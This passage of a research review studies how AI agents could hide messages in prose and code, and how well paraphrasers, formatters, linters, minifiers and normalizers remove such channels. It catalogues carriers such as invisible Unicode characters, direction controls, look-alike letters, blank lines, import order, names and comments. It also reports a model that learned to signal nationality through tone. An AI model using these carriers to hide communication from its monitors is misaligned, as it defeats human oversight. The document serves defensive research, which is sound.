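The *steganographic gap* is the receiver's improvement minus the sentinel's. Dividing the gap by the receiver's improvement gives a normalized gap, the share of the benefit that only the receiver gets. Measuring the gap requires no model of ordinary text and can reveal a code that is statistically invisible. The gap depends on how useful the hidden bits are to the receiver, so a single decisive bit can make it large, while irrelevant bits add nothing to it.

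Anwar and colleagues first checked that the measure works as expected. They showed a receiver the reasoning in plain text and showed a sentinel the same reasoning with some words in rot13. When the receiver and sentinel were equally strong models, the normalized gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words in rot13 to 1 with all words in rot13. When the sentinel was weaker, the gap was negative if few words were in rot13, because the sentinel had more to gain than the receiver from reading the reasoning.

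They then trained models on the coin-tracking task that Skaf and colleagues had used. One model learned to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and another learned two codewords for each side. With the four-codeword model as the receiver, the gap was 0.92 when the sentinel knew none of the codewords and 0.29 when the sentinel was the model that knew two of them. Sentinels also did better with more thinking time, because they often worked out the code.

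The result also depends on the task. Rot13 changes letters but not digits, so a sentinel could still use the numbers in ciphered maths reasoning to find the answer, and the gap for that task stayed near zero. The gap rose sharply when the task was to spot remarks in which the model seemed aware of being tested. A supervisor who measures the gap on the wrong task can therefore miss a working channel.

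In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them from the summaries alone. The correct decision depended on the applicant's nationality, which the summaries could not mention, and the model learned to describe one nationality in a warmer tone. The sentinel and the receiver both used the tone to predict the decision 88% of the time, so by this measure nothing was hidden, although a human reviewer might well have missed the difference in tone.

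### Paraphrasing under the same measure

Anwar and colleagues also used the gap to test paraphrasers. They taught a model six ways to mark nationality in a loan summary, and compared a decoder that knew the scheme with a sentinel that had learned only from ordinary summaries. Without the mark, the best possible accuracy was about 70%. The table shows the gap in accuracy between the decoder and the sentinel, where 0.50 means 50 percentage points.

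| Carrier | Original | Mild paraphrase | Aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-case or lower-case headings | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| "Employment" or "job" | 0.28 | 0.12 | −0.32 |
| Active or passive voice | 0.27 | −0.23 | −0.21 |
| Neutral summary, or one with invented risk categories | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

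The mild paraphraser fully removed only one carrier, the choice between active and passive voice. Its instructions came from the search for encoded reasoning in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so this result adds to the doubt about how much that search could rule out. However, the researchers had planted these codes on purpose, and maths reasoning may offer fewer places to hide one.

The heading carrier is the most informative about canonicalizing tools. A language model told to reword the text left this carrier almost intact, whereas a simple rule that put all headings in the same case would have closed it completely. Neither a rule nor a paraphrase could close the last carrier without changing the summary's claims.

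The aggressive paraphraser removed more than the mild one, but it damaged the content of 16% of the summaries, compared with 3%. In one case it changed annual expenses to monthly ones, a twelvefold error.

A channel with a negative accuracy gap may still carry information. After aggressive paraphrasing, the decoder for "employment" and "job" was right only 38% of the time, so reversing its answers would have made them right 62% of the time. The paraphraser may have swapped the two words instead of erasing the difference between them. Mutual information would be above zero in this case, but the negative gap makes it look as if no information survived.

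The method also requires a supervisor who can replay the text to both agents and test their reactions safely. It misses a receiver that deliberately does badly on the test or acts on the message only afterward. A poorly prompted sentinel makes the gap too large. With the upper-case headings, for example, the sentinel's accuracy rose from 48% to 65% once it restated each summary in its own style. Denamganaï's test needs no task with known answers, and it shows whether the recipient acts on a code, while a steganographic gap shows only that the recipient could benefit from one.

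The data processing inequality guarantees that processing a text can't increase its mutual information with a message, but usable information has no such guarantee. Anwar and colleagues point out that processing can make a text's contents easier to use, as decryption does. They trained a paraphraser that nearly closed the gap on the coin task by making the codewords understandable to the sentinel, while the receiver still benefited from reading them. A formatter could have a similar effect by accident. If it removed random variation in layout but left a deliberate carrier in place, a reader of limited ability might find the message more easily, even though the file would hold no more information about it than before.

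## What do formatters and linters remove?

Most software teams already run a formatter and a linter, so these are the easiest canonicalizing tools to apply to an agent's code. They remove most choices in layout and a few in syntax. They are much less effective at removing data hidden in the characters themselves, which can hold more than all the spacing in a file.

### Characters that look alike or don't show

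Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes some characters with no visible form. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes a test of the 235 characters that Unicode classes as control or format characters. In a terminal, a text document and a CSV file, 130 of them left no visible trace. Each character chosen freely from those 130 can encode about 7 bits, and a writer can insert as many as the file can hold.

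Even this count is incomplete, because Unicode puts some invisible characters in other classes. One such class is *variation selectors*, which choose between different forms of the character before them. Endor Labs describes how GlassWorm, a malware campaign that came to light in October 2025, used variation selectors in extensions for the editor VS Code. Users had downloaded these extensions more than 35,000 times. NYU's *GlassWorm Malware Hides in Invisible Open-Source Code* reports that the campaign reached hundreds of repositories. MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information* also mentions private-use characters, which Unicode reserves for custom purposes and which usually appear blank if no font defines them.

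Spaces offer fewer choices. *Innamark* (Hellmeier, Norkowski and colleagues, 2025) counts 17 space characters in Unicode and identifies five that readers don't notice in place of an ordinary space and that survive in most of the applications tested. Choosing freely among these five and the ordinary space can encode about 2.6 bits per space. Python accepts the unusual spaces only inside strings and comments, while JavaScript accepts them wherever an ordinary space is allowed.

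Look-alike letters are also hard to catch. Curl's *detecting malicious unicode* (2025) describes how a contributor to curl, a widely used data-transfer program, submitted a clean-up of some scripts in which he had replaced one letter of a web address with a look-alike. No reviewer or automatic check detected it. GitHub's comparison view marked such a line as changed, but the old and new versions looked identical.

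### Trojan Source and the warnings that followed

*Direction controls* are invisible characters that tell a display which way to run text, so that Arabic or Hebrew can stand next to English. Boucher and Anderson (2023), in *Trojan Source*, showed that these characters can make a program look different to a reviewer than to a compiler. Most compilers accept them inside comments and strings, but their effect on the display can extend past the end of the comment. In one Python example, a function appears to subtract 50 from a bank balance of 100, but the balance stays at 100 because a `return` that looks like part of the docstring runs and ends the function early.

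Boucher and Anderson built working examples in twelve languages. In ten of them, they could also define two functions whose names looked the same, one with a Latin "H" and the other with a Cyrillic one. In C#, a variable's name can also contain direction controls without changing which variable it refers to. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) lists Trojan Source among the risks for coding agents because a supervisor might approve a command that differs from the one on the screen.

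Boucher and Anderson warned nineteen organisations before they published their findings in 2021, and nine promised a fix. Their paper records these responses:

| Tool | Response |
|---|---|
| Rust compiler | Error for direction controls; it already warned about look-alike names |
| GCC, a C and C++ compiler | Warning for misused direction controls |
| LLVM, the project behind the clang compiler | A check in its linter, clang-tidy, but no compiler warning |
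| Java | No change, because the Java team considers this a problem for editors |
| VS Code and GitLab | Both show direction controls and possible look-alikes |
| GitHub and Bitbucket | Both show direction controls |

Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, made no change either. In a statement that CERT/CC reproduces, its developers pointed out that the JavaScript specification requires support for these characters. Boucher and Anderson argue that compilers should reject misleading uses anyway, because a defence there protects the most software.

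These warnings protect people from misreading code, which is a narrower goal than closing a hidden channel. GCC's *[PATCH] libcpp* warns by default only about direction controls that lack their closing partner. A properly closed pair can't disturb the display outside its comment, so this default is enough against the attack, but the pair can still carry information. GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) covered only direction controls. GitHub (2025) extended the warning to other hidden text, which a language model may read although a person can't see it. A warning on a web page also leaves the file unchanged, and it does little if no person opens the page.

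Automatically deleting every suspicious character would do harm. With GitHub's help, Boucher and Anderson searched more than a billion public commits (saved sets of changes) for unclosed direction controls in comments and strings. Of the 7,444 results, 98.8% were harmless uses, such as text in right-to-left languages.

### What Unicode normalization folds

*Unicode normalization* replaces different encodings of the same text with a single one. The standard defines two levels. Canonical normalization (NFC and NFD) merges sequences that stand for the same character, such as the single code point "é" and an "e" followed by a combining accent. Compatibility normalization (NFKC and NFKD) also merges characters that differ in appearance or typographic use. It turns the single character "ﬁ" into the letters "fi", a full-width "Ａ" into "A", and 15 of the 16 unusual spaces into the ordinary space.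 Those 15 include all five that Hellmeier and colleagues selected.

Neither level of Unicode normalization merges the Latin "o" with the Cyrillic "о", because they belong to different alphabets. Both also keep zero-width characters, variation selectors and direction controls, so a tool that only normalizes Unicode leaves the largest carriers of hidden data in this layer intact. The first stage of the filter in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* normalizes text and, in separate steps, strips invisible characters and replaces look-alikes.

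Whether a tool can safely change a character depends on where it appears in the code. Python applies NFKC to names when it reads a program, so a tool can safely do the same to names in the file. Inside a string, however, changing "10²" to "102" changes what the program prints. Boucher and Anderson suggest that programs which need direction controls should produce them with escape sequences, visible codes such as `\u202e`. Escaping preserves the information and the program's output, but lets a reviewer see the character. In an ordinary comment, a tool can delete invisible characters without affecting behaviour.

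The curl project uses a simpler rule, under which its automatic checks now reject any character outside ASCII, the basic set of 128 characters, except for a short list of permitted sequences and files. The developers replaced most of the existing exceptions in their test files with escape sequences. The rule closes nearly the whole character layer for a project written in English, but it would heavily restrict a team that writes comments in Chinese or Arabic. ASCII also contains look-alikes, such as the capital "I" that fraudsters used in place of the final "l" when they registered paypaI.com in July 2000.

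Running a formatter does not replace these checks. Black does not edit the contents of comments, so invisible characters in them survive. Black's *Change Log* records that the tool has also stopped converting form feeds, an old page-break character, into newlines inside docstrings. Formatted code can therefore again differ in which of the two characters it uses there, a difference Black used to erase.

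### How a formatter works

A formatter parses the program, discards the original layout and prints the code again by fixed rules. If the printed version depended only on the program's tree and its comments, every layout of the same program would give the same output, and layout could carry nothing. In practice, formatters also copy some layout choices from the original. Write *T*(*p*) for the tree of program *p*, with its comments, and *k*(*p*) for the copied choices. The output is then

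*c*(*p*) = print(*T*(*p*), *k*(*p*)),

and the layout information that survives can't exceed the entropy of *k*(*p*).

Black works from a concrete syntax tree. It first puts each statement on a single line, then splits any line longer than 88 characters at brackets. If that isn't enough, it gives every item its own line. *Code stylometry vs formatting and minification* lists indentation, blank lines, string quotes, literals and parentheses among the things Black changes, but Black does not standardize all of them. For example, it keeps redundant parentheses inside a longer expression, as in `(a * b) + c`, although an abstract syntax tree would not record them.

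Prettier, a formatter for JavaScript and related languages, turns the syntax tree into nested groups of text with possible line breaks. It prints each group on one line if the group fits and splits it across lines otherwise. gofmt, the standard formatter for Go, has no maximum line length and uses the original line numbers to decide where to break lines. clang-format, for C++ and similar languages, divides the code into statements without building a full syntax tree. It assigns a penalty to each possible line break and looks for the combination with the lowest total penalty.

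### Layout choices that survive

The documentation of each formatter names choices that it leaves to the author on purpose, usually because they help readers.

| Formatter | Choices it copies from the author |
|---|---|
| Black | A trailing comma that keeps a list at one item per line; most single blank lines inside functions; one or two blank lines at the top level; the type of line ending in the file's first line |
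| Prettier | Whether an object's first entry starts on a new line, which keeps the whole object spread over several lines; single blank lines between statements |
| gofmt | Most line breaks inside lists and function calls; single blank lines |
| clang-format, with its LLVM settings | Single blank lines; the grouping of `#include` lines, which load other files |

Any choice that a formatter leaves unchanged can still carry hidden information. Running Black on the two versions of `mean_length` removes all five differences in layout. But the function has four main statements, and Black would keep a single blank line in any of the three gaps between them. A writer could use those gaps to hide three more bits, which comparing only Versions A and B does not reveal.

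Blank lines can hide more data in a longer file. Suppose a file has 100 places where a blank line is optional, and programmers normally put one in a tenth of them. The choice of where to put blank lines can then hide up to about 47 bits without changing how common they are. Real capacity would be lower, because people put blank lines where a new step begins, and one in the middle of a step might look odd.

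Formatter settings can remove some of these carriers. Black has an option to ignore trailing commas when splitting lines, and Prettier has one that joins an object onto a single line whenever it fits. clang-format can remove all optional blank lines. Black and gofmt have no such setting, so a supervisor would need a separate tool to remove blank lines first, which would make the code somewhat harder to read.

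The author can also switch a formatter off. Black skips everything between the comments `# fmt: off` and `# fmt: on`, and any line that ends in `# fmt: skip`. Prettier and clang-format have similar markers. The full layout channel returns inside these regions, so a supervisor should reject the comments or strip them before formatting. The supervisor also has to pin the tool's version and settings, since clang-format alone has well over a hundred options and each combination defines a different standard form.

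### Linters that report and linters that rewrite

A linter that only reports problems is a passive warden, meaning that it removes nothing by itself. It affects a hidden channel only when a failed check blocks the change, as curl's check does. The writer must then submit another version, and only versions that pass can carry a message.

How much capacity a linter rule removes depends on how many forms it permits. A rule that requires double quotes leaves one form for most strings, so it removes as much capacity as a formatter would. A rule that limits lines to 88 characters still lets the writer choose where to break a long line. Many linters also accept a comment that exempts a line from a rule, such as `# noqa` in Python, which gives the writer another choice.

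A linter that rewrites code determines which form the code takes. For example, Ruff and the JavaScript linter ESLint can replace one way of writing a comparison with another or put imports in order.

Eight import statements can be written in 8! = 40,320 orders, so the choice of order can carry up to log₂(8!) ≈ 15.3 bits of hidden information. A single rule that sorts them into one standard order removes all of that capacity.

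This result requires a sorter that also ignores the author's grouping. gofmt sorts imports within each group but keeps the groups that the author separated with blank lines. With eight imports in at most two groups, the author can still produce 255 different results, which hold about 8 bits. With any number of groups, there are 545,835 results and about 19 bits, compared with 22.3 bits before sorting. Most of those results would look strange to a reviewer. Ruff's import rule avoids the problem by grouping imports itself, according to whether each module belongs to the standard library, an outside package or the project.

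Even with a strict import sorter, the writer can still choose the form of each import. They can use `import math` and call `math.ceil`, or use `from math import ceil` and call `ceil`. With eight imports, that choice alone can encode up to eight bits. Sorting can also break a program, because Python runs a module's code when it first imports it, and some programs depend on the order in which this happens.

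### Measured residuals in an agent's messages

Few studies directly measure what survives normalization in source code. The closest figures come from the egress monitor that Alfredo Metere of the company Enclawed described in May 2026. He wrote an encoder and a matching decoder for each carrier, hid random bits in ordinary messages and measured how many the decoder could recover after the monitor's filter had run. For the carriers below, he ran 20 trials under each of two settings. By default, the filter makes only changes that a human reader can't see, and it blocks passwords and similar secrets. Its remaining stages only record what they would have done.

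| Carrier | Hidden bits that survive by default | With every stage enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width and other invisible characters | 0% | 0% |
| Direction controls | 0% | 0% |
| Look-alike letters | 0% | 0% |
| Order of keys in JSON, a common data format | 0% | 0% |
| Number of spaces | 100% | 0% |
| Repeated punctuation | 100% | 0% |
| Choice between synonyms | 100% | 0% |
| Blocks of encoded data | 100% | 0% |

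The table divides in two because tools can change some things without loss and not others. Readers don't miss a zero-width character removed from a message, but changing the message's words or spacing might damage a table or a quotation. Spacing is safer to change in code than in prose because a programming language's grammar specifies which spaces matter. A formatter can standardize most of the others without changing the program. A filter that collapses runs of spaces would still be unsuitable for source files, because it would destroy the indentation that Python depends on.

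The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, partly because Metere built both the encoders and the defence, which is part of his company's product. In the synonym test, a fixed list of replacements erased choices between words on the list, but a writer could keep the channel by choosing between words missing from it. Metere accepts that no finite set of rules covers every habit of phrasing and offers a rewriting model to address this, but he did not include it in the measurements. The results for invisible characters and key order are more likely to hold with other encoders, because a tool can delete a whole class of characters or sort all the keys without anticipating a particular scheme.

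### What formatters leave alone

After Black and an import sorter run on the two versions of `mean_length`, five of the eleven differences remain, namely three names, the comment and the form of the addition. Counting these as five bits assumes a choice between two given versions, but a comment can be worded in far more than two ways. Roger and Greenblatt found about 600 bits per kilobyte in the prose of a small language model. At that rate, the 31 characters of "Average word length, rounded up" would hold about 19 bits, more than the order of eight imports can hold. The actual number is probably lower, because a comment has to fit the code beside it.

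The choice of name can survive both kinds of tool, because a formatter can't determine whether `words` or `tokens` is the better name, and some linters only check whether a name follows a pattern, such as lower-case words joined by underscores. *Code stylometry vs formatting and minification* found that a program trained to recognise authors was right 68% of the time before the formatter Black was run and 53% of the time afterwards.

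Formatters also keep the contents of literals, the fixed values written into a program. Black standardizes the case of letters in numbers, so `0XAB` becomes `0xAB`, but it leaves `1000` and `1_000` as they are. It does not reword error messages or reorder the entries of a dictionary, because either change could affect what the program does.

Most choices of syntax survive formatting because formatters' developers promise not to alter the program's structure, which is also why formatters are safe to use. The writer can still choose between a loop and a comprehension, or between `total += len(word)` and `total = total + len(word)`. Functions often work equally well in any order within a file, and none of the four formatters sorts them. The order of eight such functions holds 15.3 bits, the same as the order of eight imports.

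## What do minifiers and structural normalizers remove?

Formatters and import sorters leave a writer free to choose names, the wording of comments and most of the syntax. Minifiers and structural normalizers also edit the syntax tree, which removes most of the freedom in names and comments. They still leave names that other code depends on, the text inside strings, and most choices between equivalent constructions. Published code watermarks help count those constructions, because their designers had to work out how many bits an ordinary file can hold.

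### How a minifier works

A minifier parses source code into a syntax tree, edits the tree, and prints it back as code in as few characters as it can. Parsing discards spacing and merges different spellings of the same value, such as `1000` and `1_000`. Most minifiers also drop ordinary comments.

The minifier then finds each variable's scope, the part of the program where the name refers to that variable, and replaces the name with a short one throughout. Terser, a JavaScript minifier, chooses the new letters by how often each character occurs in the code. If the tool ignores the old names when it assigns the new ones, the choice between `words` and `tokens` has no effect on the output.

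Constant folding replaces a calculation on fixed values with its result, so `60 * 60 * 24` becomes `86400`. This removes any information hidden in how the calculation was written.

Many minifiers also delete dead code, which is code that never runs or whose result is never used. This matters because a function that is never called can contain anything. By default, Terser removes unreachable statements and unused local variables but keeps unused functions at the top level of a file. According to Google's *Advanced Compilation*, Closure Compiler's advanced mode determines which code to keep by following every path the program can take from its starting point. Python Minifier has no general step for removing dead code, but it can remove some statements that do nothing.

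### Names and strings that survive

A minifier can rename something safely only if it can find every reference to it, so by default Python Minifier keeps the names at the top level of a file. When a user lets the tool rename these too, `collections.Counter(...)` becomes `B.Counter(...)` in the example from Python Minifier's *Rename Globals*. The tool renames the module inside the file but has to keep the attribute `Counter`, which is defined outside the file. The string `'Contents:'` also stays, because the program prints it.

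Parameter names, such as `text` in `mean_length`, survive for a similar reason. The maintainer of Python Minifier explained in a GitHub discussion (2023) that other code may pass arguments by name, even to a function in a file that nobody imports.

Closure Compiler's advanced mode renames attributes and top-level names, but developers must declare every name that outside code uses. According to Google's *Understanding the Restrictions Imposed by the Closure Compiler*, the tool never renames strings, so a program breaks if it looks up a renamed attribute by its original name in quotes. Error messages, file paths and dictionary keys therefore pass through even the most aggressive settings.

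Some text survives minification only because of default settings. Python Minifier keeps docstrings unless the user asks otherwise, and Terser keeps comments that contain `@license` or `@preserve` or begin with an exclamation mark. Python Minifier also doesn't rename top-level names in any file that calls `eval()` or one of several similar functions, because such a call can refer to a variable in ways the tool can't detect. These exemptions give the code's author some control over what the tool leaves unchanged, as `# fmt: off` does in Black. A supervisor would have to change the defaults and check for code that triggers an exemption.

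### The running example after normalization

A Python minifier removes nine of the eleven differences between the two versions of `mean_length`: the five in layout, the three names and the comment. The order of the imports and the form of the addition remain. Minifiers often merge neighbouring imports into one line, but according to the documentation of mnfy, another Python minifier, this keeps them in the same order.

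Barkhordar and Thapa's structural normalizer leaves the same two differences. It would turn Version A into something like this:

```python
import math
import re

def mean_length(v_0):
    v_1 = re.findall('\\w+', v_0)
    v_2 = 0
    for v_3 in v_1:
        v_2 += len(v_3)
    return math.ceil(v_2 / max(len(v_1), 1))
```

Version B would have the imports in the opposite order and `v_2 = v_2 + len(v_3)` in the loop. This normalizer also renamed the parameter `text`, so its output can be used to compare or review programs but can't safely replace the original file.

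An import sorter would remove one of the two remaining differences. Removing the other requires a rule about addition, and ordinary minifiers have few such rules.

### Counting the choices with a watermark

Choi and colleagues give the most detailed count of such choices in Python. Their watermark stores 2 bits in each variable's naming style, which can be `snake_case`, `camelCase`, `PascalCase` or `ALL_CAPS`. It stores 1 more bit at each "site", a place where the code could use either construction from one of eight pairs.

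They treat both forms in a pair as equivalent, but most of the pairs have exceptions:

| Pair | When the two forms can behave differently |
|---|---|
| `x = x + 1` or `x += 1` | With a list that another variable also refers to |
| `a < b` or `b > a` | When evaluating `a` affects `b`, or the reverse |
| `y == x` or `x == y` | The same |
| Loop with `append`, or comprehension | When later code uses the loop variable |
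| `if`/`else` block, or `x if c else y` | No difference if both branches only set the same variable |
| `a + b` or `b + a` | With strings and lists, where order matters |
| `[]` or `list()` | When the program has redefined `list` |
| `== None` or `is None` | With objects that define their own equality test |

Choi and colleagues checked that all 1,750 of their watermarked files still parsed, but that check would not detect a program that runs and gives a different answer.

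GPT-4.1 also solved 250 programming problems. Its files averaged 108.8 lines and 92.1 bits, or about 0.85 bits per line. Of these, 26.5 bits came from the eight pairs and the rest from naming style. Llama 4's solutions to the same problems held almost the same number of bits per line, but they were shorter and averaged 51.7 bits.

These figures include choices that a reader would notice. Most Python programmers write variables in `snake_case`, so a file that mixed four styles would look strange. Suppose 95% of variables use `snake_case` and the other three styles share the rest equally. The entropy of the style is then 0.37 bits per variable instead of 2, and the 32 variables in an average GPT-4.1 file hold about 12 bits instead of 64. The scheme also adds some capacity by lengthening single-word names, such as `n` to `n_count`, so that they can show a style. This is acceptable for a watermark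 because it doesn't need to be inconspicuous.

The pairs also overlap. The addition in `mean_length` could be written as `total += len(word)`, `total = total + len(word)` or `total = len(word) + total`. Two pairs apply to this line, but together they give three forms rather than four, so the line holds at most 1.6 bits.

### Four levels of change

Each of Choi and colleagues' four levels of change corresponds roughly to a kind of canonicalizing tool.

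| Level | Changes | Tool | Effect on the watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Formatting | Spacing, comments, blank lines, import order | Formatter, import sorter | None |
| 2. Syntactic | New variable names, added dead code, reordered statements | Minifier, for the names | At most 2 bits per renamed variable |
| 3. Structural | Swapped operands, loops turned into comprehensions | Rewriting linter, structural normalizer with rules for the pairs | Every site of the pairs it covers |
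| 4. Algorithmic | Another model writes the program again | Language-model rewriting | Almost nothing survives |

Choi and colleagues prove that formatting does not affect any site. Their mistake about import order does not matter here, because no carrier involves an import. Black and an import sorter would therefore leave all 92 bits in place.

Python Minifier would remove the naming style of local variables, but none of the fifteen options in its documentation merges any of the eight pairs, so the 26.5 structural bits would remain, along with the style of top-level names. Terser, which works on JavaScript, goes a little further by moving constants to the left of a comparison by default, so `foo == 42` becomes `42 == foo`. It exchanges `<` and `>` only if the user enables an option marked unsafe, because evaluating an operand can run code and the exchange changes the order of evaluation.

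### Why a short message survives partial normalization

The watermark encodes a 24-bit identifier for the model. Choi and colleagues add eight check bits, each computed from a fixed selection of the identifier's bits, so that a reader can recover a few missing bits from the rest. A secret key then assigns each site in the file to one of the 32 bit positions. A file that can hold 64 bits gives each position two votes.

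If a tool changes three sites in that file, their votes probably fall on three different positions, leaving each with one correct vote and one wrong one. The reader treats these ties as missing bits and restores them from the check bits. In a longer file, each position has more votes, and the correct ones outnumber the wrong ones.

The table shows how often the reader recovered the whole identifier. The attack on operand order, the most common of the eight pairs, changed every site where that order carried a bit. The last test flipped a random tenth of all sites.

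| Files, by available bits | Average lines | Eight variables renamed | Operand order attacked | 10% of sites flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, 32–39 | 42 | 1.6% | 41.6% | 9.8% |
| Human-written, 40–55 | 60 | 5.2% | 63.2% | 20.4% |
| Human-written, 56–87 | 94 | 59.6% | 70.4% | 44.8% |
| Human-written, 88–151 | 153 | 100% | 80.0% | 77.9% |
| Human-written, 152 or more | 463 | 99.6% | 81.6% | 94.1% |
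| GPT-4.1, 92 on average | 109 | 58.8% | 78.8% | Not tested |
| Llama 4, 52 on average | 59 | 24.4% | 71.2% | Not tested |

The identifier almost always survived attacks on rare pairs. A typical file has so few comparisons with `None` that losing them all hardly matters. GPT-4.1's files did worse under renaming than human-written files with a similar average number of bits, probably because they varied more in size and a quarter of them had 53 bits or fewer.

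Increasing the number of check bits from eight to 32 raised recovery in the middle group after eight renames from 59.6% to 97.6%. But it lowered recovery after the attack on operand order from 70.4% to 29.9%, because the votes from the same sites were spread across more positions.

A general limit lies behind these results. Suppose a file has *N* one-bit sites and a tool standardizes a fraction *e* of them. If the reader knows which sites the tool covers, the others can still carry up to

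(1 − *e*) · *N*

bits. With 92 bits of room, a tool would have to remove 74% before a 24-bit message became impossible. Standardizing the style of every variable name removes only 71%. The 26.5 bits that remain are too few for Choi and colleagues' scheme, which needs at least 32, but a more economical code could still fit the identifier into them. A yes or no needs only one site that the tool has missed.

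### Erasing the marks with the detector's own first step

Choi and colleagues' detector first normalizes the code by converting variable names to `snake_case`, making all comparisons face the same way, and sorting the operands of additions and equality tests. This step is necessary because the writer and the reader must list the same sites in the same order, whatever message the file contains.

A defender can run that step and keep the result. All versions of a file that differ only in the message then become identical, so the residual capacity of these carriers falls to zero. The defender needs the list of pairs but not the secret key. Anderson and Petitcolas predicted this outcome for any tool that covers every equivalence the author exploits, and *Disappearing Ink* makes the same point about watermarks built from rewriting rules.

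A tool can also remove hidden information without standardizing the code, by applying reversible rewriting rules at random. *Disappearing Ink* proves that after enough steps, the result depends only on the group of programs reachable by those rules, and not on which member the writer chose. A supervisor removes no more bits this way than with a standard form covering the same group, and gets a different file on every run.

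*Disappearing Ink* also tested ordinary minifiers against a different type of watermark, which biases a model's choice of each token (a word or piece of a word) according to the few tokens before it. Detection requires those short runs of tokens to stay intact, and renaming breaks them. The paper measured detection by AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a marked file higher than an unmarked one, where 0.5 is guessing. Before minification, each of the three schemes scored above 0.9 with suitable settings. Afterward, all scores with Python Minifier and 99.7% of those with UglifyJS fell between 0.4 and 0.6.

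These scores show only that the original detectors no longer work. The files still contain traces of the mark in the model's biased choices of syntax, and a detector designed for minified code might find some of them.

### Marks designed to survive renaming

Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MATRIX*, put a mark into both names and syntax and count the code as marked if either shows it, so a tool that destroys only one does little to prevent detection. Detection succeeded in 97% to 100% of cases after Black, in 96% to 98.67% after random renaming, and in 92% to 98% after pyrefact, a tool that restructures Python code by fixed rules. These tests used only files with room for the mark in both names and syntax. They also measured whether a mark was present, which is easier than recovering a 24-bit message.

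A general-purpose tool may do little against carriers it was not designed for. Pyrefact, for example, rewrote the code, but the names still carried the mark. A minifier would remove the names but leave the syntax, so closing this channel would require both renaming and rules for every construction the scheme uses.

Nie and colleagues keep those rules secret, and they acknowledge that anyone who knew them could "trivially strip the watermark". The rules are also hard to infer from marked files, because many patterns of choices stand for the same message and the scheme picks one at random each time. Across 12 sites and four messages, the frequency of each form depended only weakly on the message. A supervisor looking for suspicious statistics would probably miss such a channel, but standardizing the constructions would close it even if nobody had detected it.

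*SynMark* (Xu, Liu and Yin, 2026) embeds an 8-bit message during generation by biasing the model's choice of tokens. Earlier schemes of this type used the preceding tokens to decide which part of the message to encode next, so renaming a variable could cause the decoder to misidentify that part. SynMark instead uses a small network trained to select the same part of the message for equivalent pieces of code.

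The reader read 88.52% of the bits correctly from CodeLlama's code, and 82.27% after the researchers renamed every identifier. For DeepSeek-Coder, the figures were 86.99% and 83.77%. Guessing would give 50%. If errors are independent and equally likely for 0 and 1, each hidden bit carries an estimated 1 − *H*(*a*) bits of information, where *a* is the accuracy and *H* is binary entropy. For CodeLlama, that gives about 3.9 of the 8 bits before renaming and 2.6 after.

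Changes to syntax reduced accuracy more. In code by a third model, OpenCoder, accuracy fell from 80.26% to 64.21% after one to three rewrites of loops, conditionals, updates and declarations. By the same estimate, the message shrank from 2.3 bits to 0.5. Xu and colleagues did not test a formatter. Adding comments and dead code barely affected the result, but a minifier would delete comments and any part of the message stored in them.

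### How complete can a list of equivalences be?

A normalizer needs a rule for each equivalence it removes, and published lists differ widely in length. Choi and colleagues use eight pairs. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) has 14 transformations, including swapping `if` and `else` branches, splitting strings and adding functions that never run. ACW, an earlier watermark, uses 45 rules from a commercial refactoring tool.

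A language model can easily extend such a list. In *Auto-SPT*, Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2025) found only eight distinct transformations in the earlier work they surveyed. They repeatedly showed a model the list so far and asked for new ones, obtaining 20 more. They then had a model write code for each transformation and tested the transformations on 1,000 Python programs. One of the new transformations worked on 840 of the programs and another on 11, but every program allowed at least nine.

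A model trained to recognise equivalent code was used to measure how far the transformations moved a program from its original form. It gives 0 to programs it classifies as equivalent and 1 to those it classifies as different. Combinations of the new transformations averaged 0.947, compared with 0.243 for earlier methods, although the programs still passed the same tests.

No list of rules can therefore be complete, but a supervisor may not need a complete one. Many of Hooda and colleagues' transformations turn simple code into something elaborate, such as a chain of generators or arithmetic on individual bits. A reviewer would ask why an agent had written a simple loop that way. The most important rules cover forms that are all common in ordinary code, such as `+=` and its longer equivalent. A supervisor could find these forms by counting constructions in existing projects.

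Each added rule can also break the program. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) reports that 23 of 39 C and C++ transformations changed program behaviour when checked manually, although the four publications they came from had presented them as preserving it. Even a mature tool can introduce errors. In the experiments of *Disappearing Ink*, PyMinifier (not to be confused with Python Minifier) made 0.21% of programs fail their tests. In the cases the researchers inspected, it had replaced a one-element tuple with the bare element.

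Tests catch some of these errors. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* accepts a transformed program if every test gives the same result as before. But tests cover only the inputs someone thought to include. A rule that swapped `a + b` and `b + a` would pass a test suite that used only numbers, but it would break string concatenation.

### Words and comments

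The watermark counts leave out the two carriers that probably hold the most information. Choi and colleagues count the style of a name but not the words in it. If each variable had eight equally natural names, choosing one would encode 3 bits, and the 32 variables in an average GPT-4.1 file would encode 96 bits, more than naming style and all eight pairs combined. The true number depends on how predictable names are in context, and no published study seems to have measured it.

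Comments leave even more room for hidden data. At Roger and Greenblatt's rate of about 600 bits per kilobyte, three 60-character comments would hold 108 bits, more than the watermark's capacity in an average GPT-4.1 file. Choi and colleagues don't use comments because anyone can delete them.

Minifiers are therefore more useful against hidden channels than their effect on the watermarks suggests. They leave the eight pairs unchanged, but they delete ordinary comments and replace local names, where an agent could hide the most information without writing odd code.

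Python Minifier keeps docstrings by default, which leaves much of this capacity in place. Barkhordar and Thapa found a docstring in all of GPT-5's solutions, and a 100-character docstring would hold about 60 bits at the same rate. Removing docstrings is usually safe, but some programs read their own, for example to print a help message.

Public names are harder to change, because a tool also has to change all the code that uses them. Twenty public functions with four plausible names each would hold 40 bits. A supervisor could remove this choice without any tool by specifying the names before the agent starts work.

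## Can the author still be recognised after normalization?

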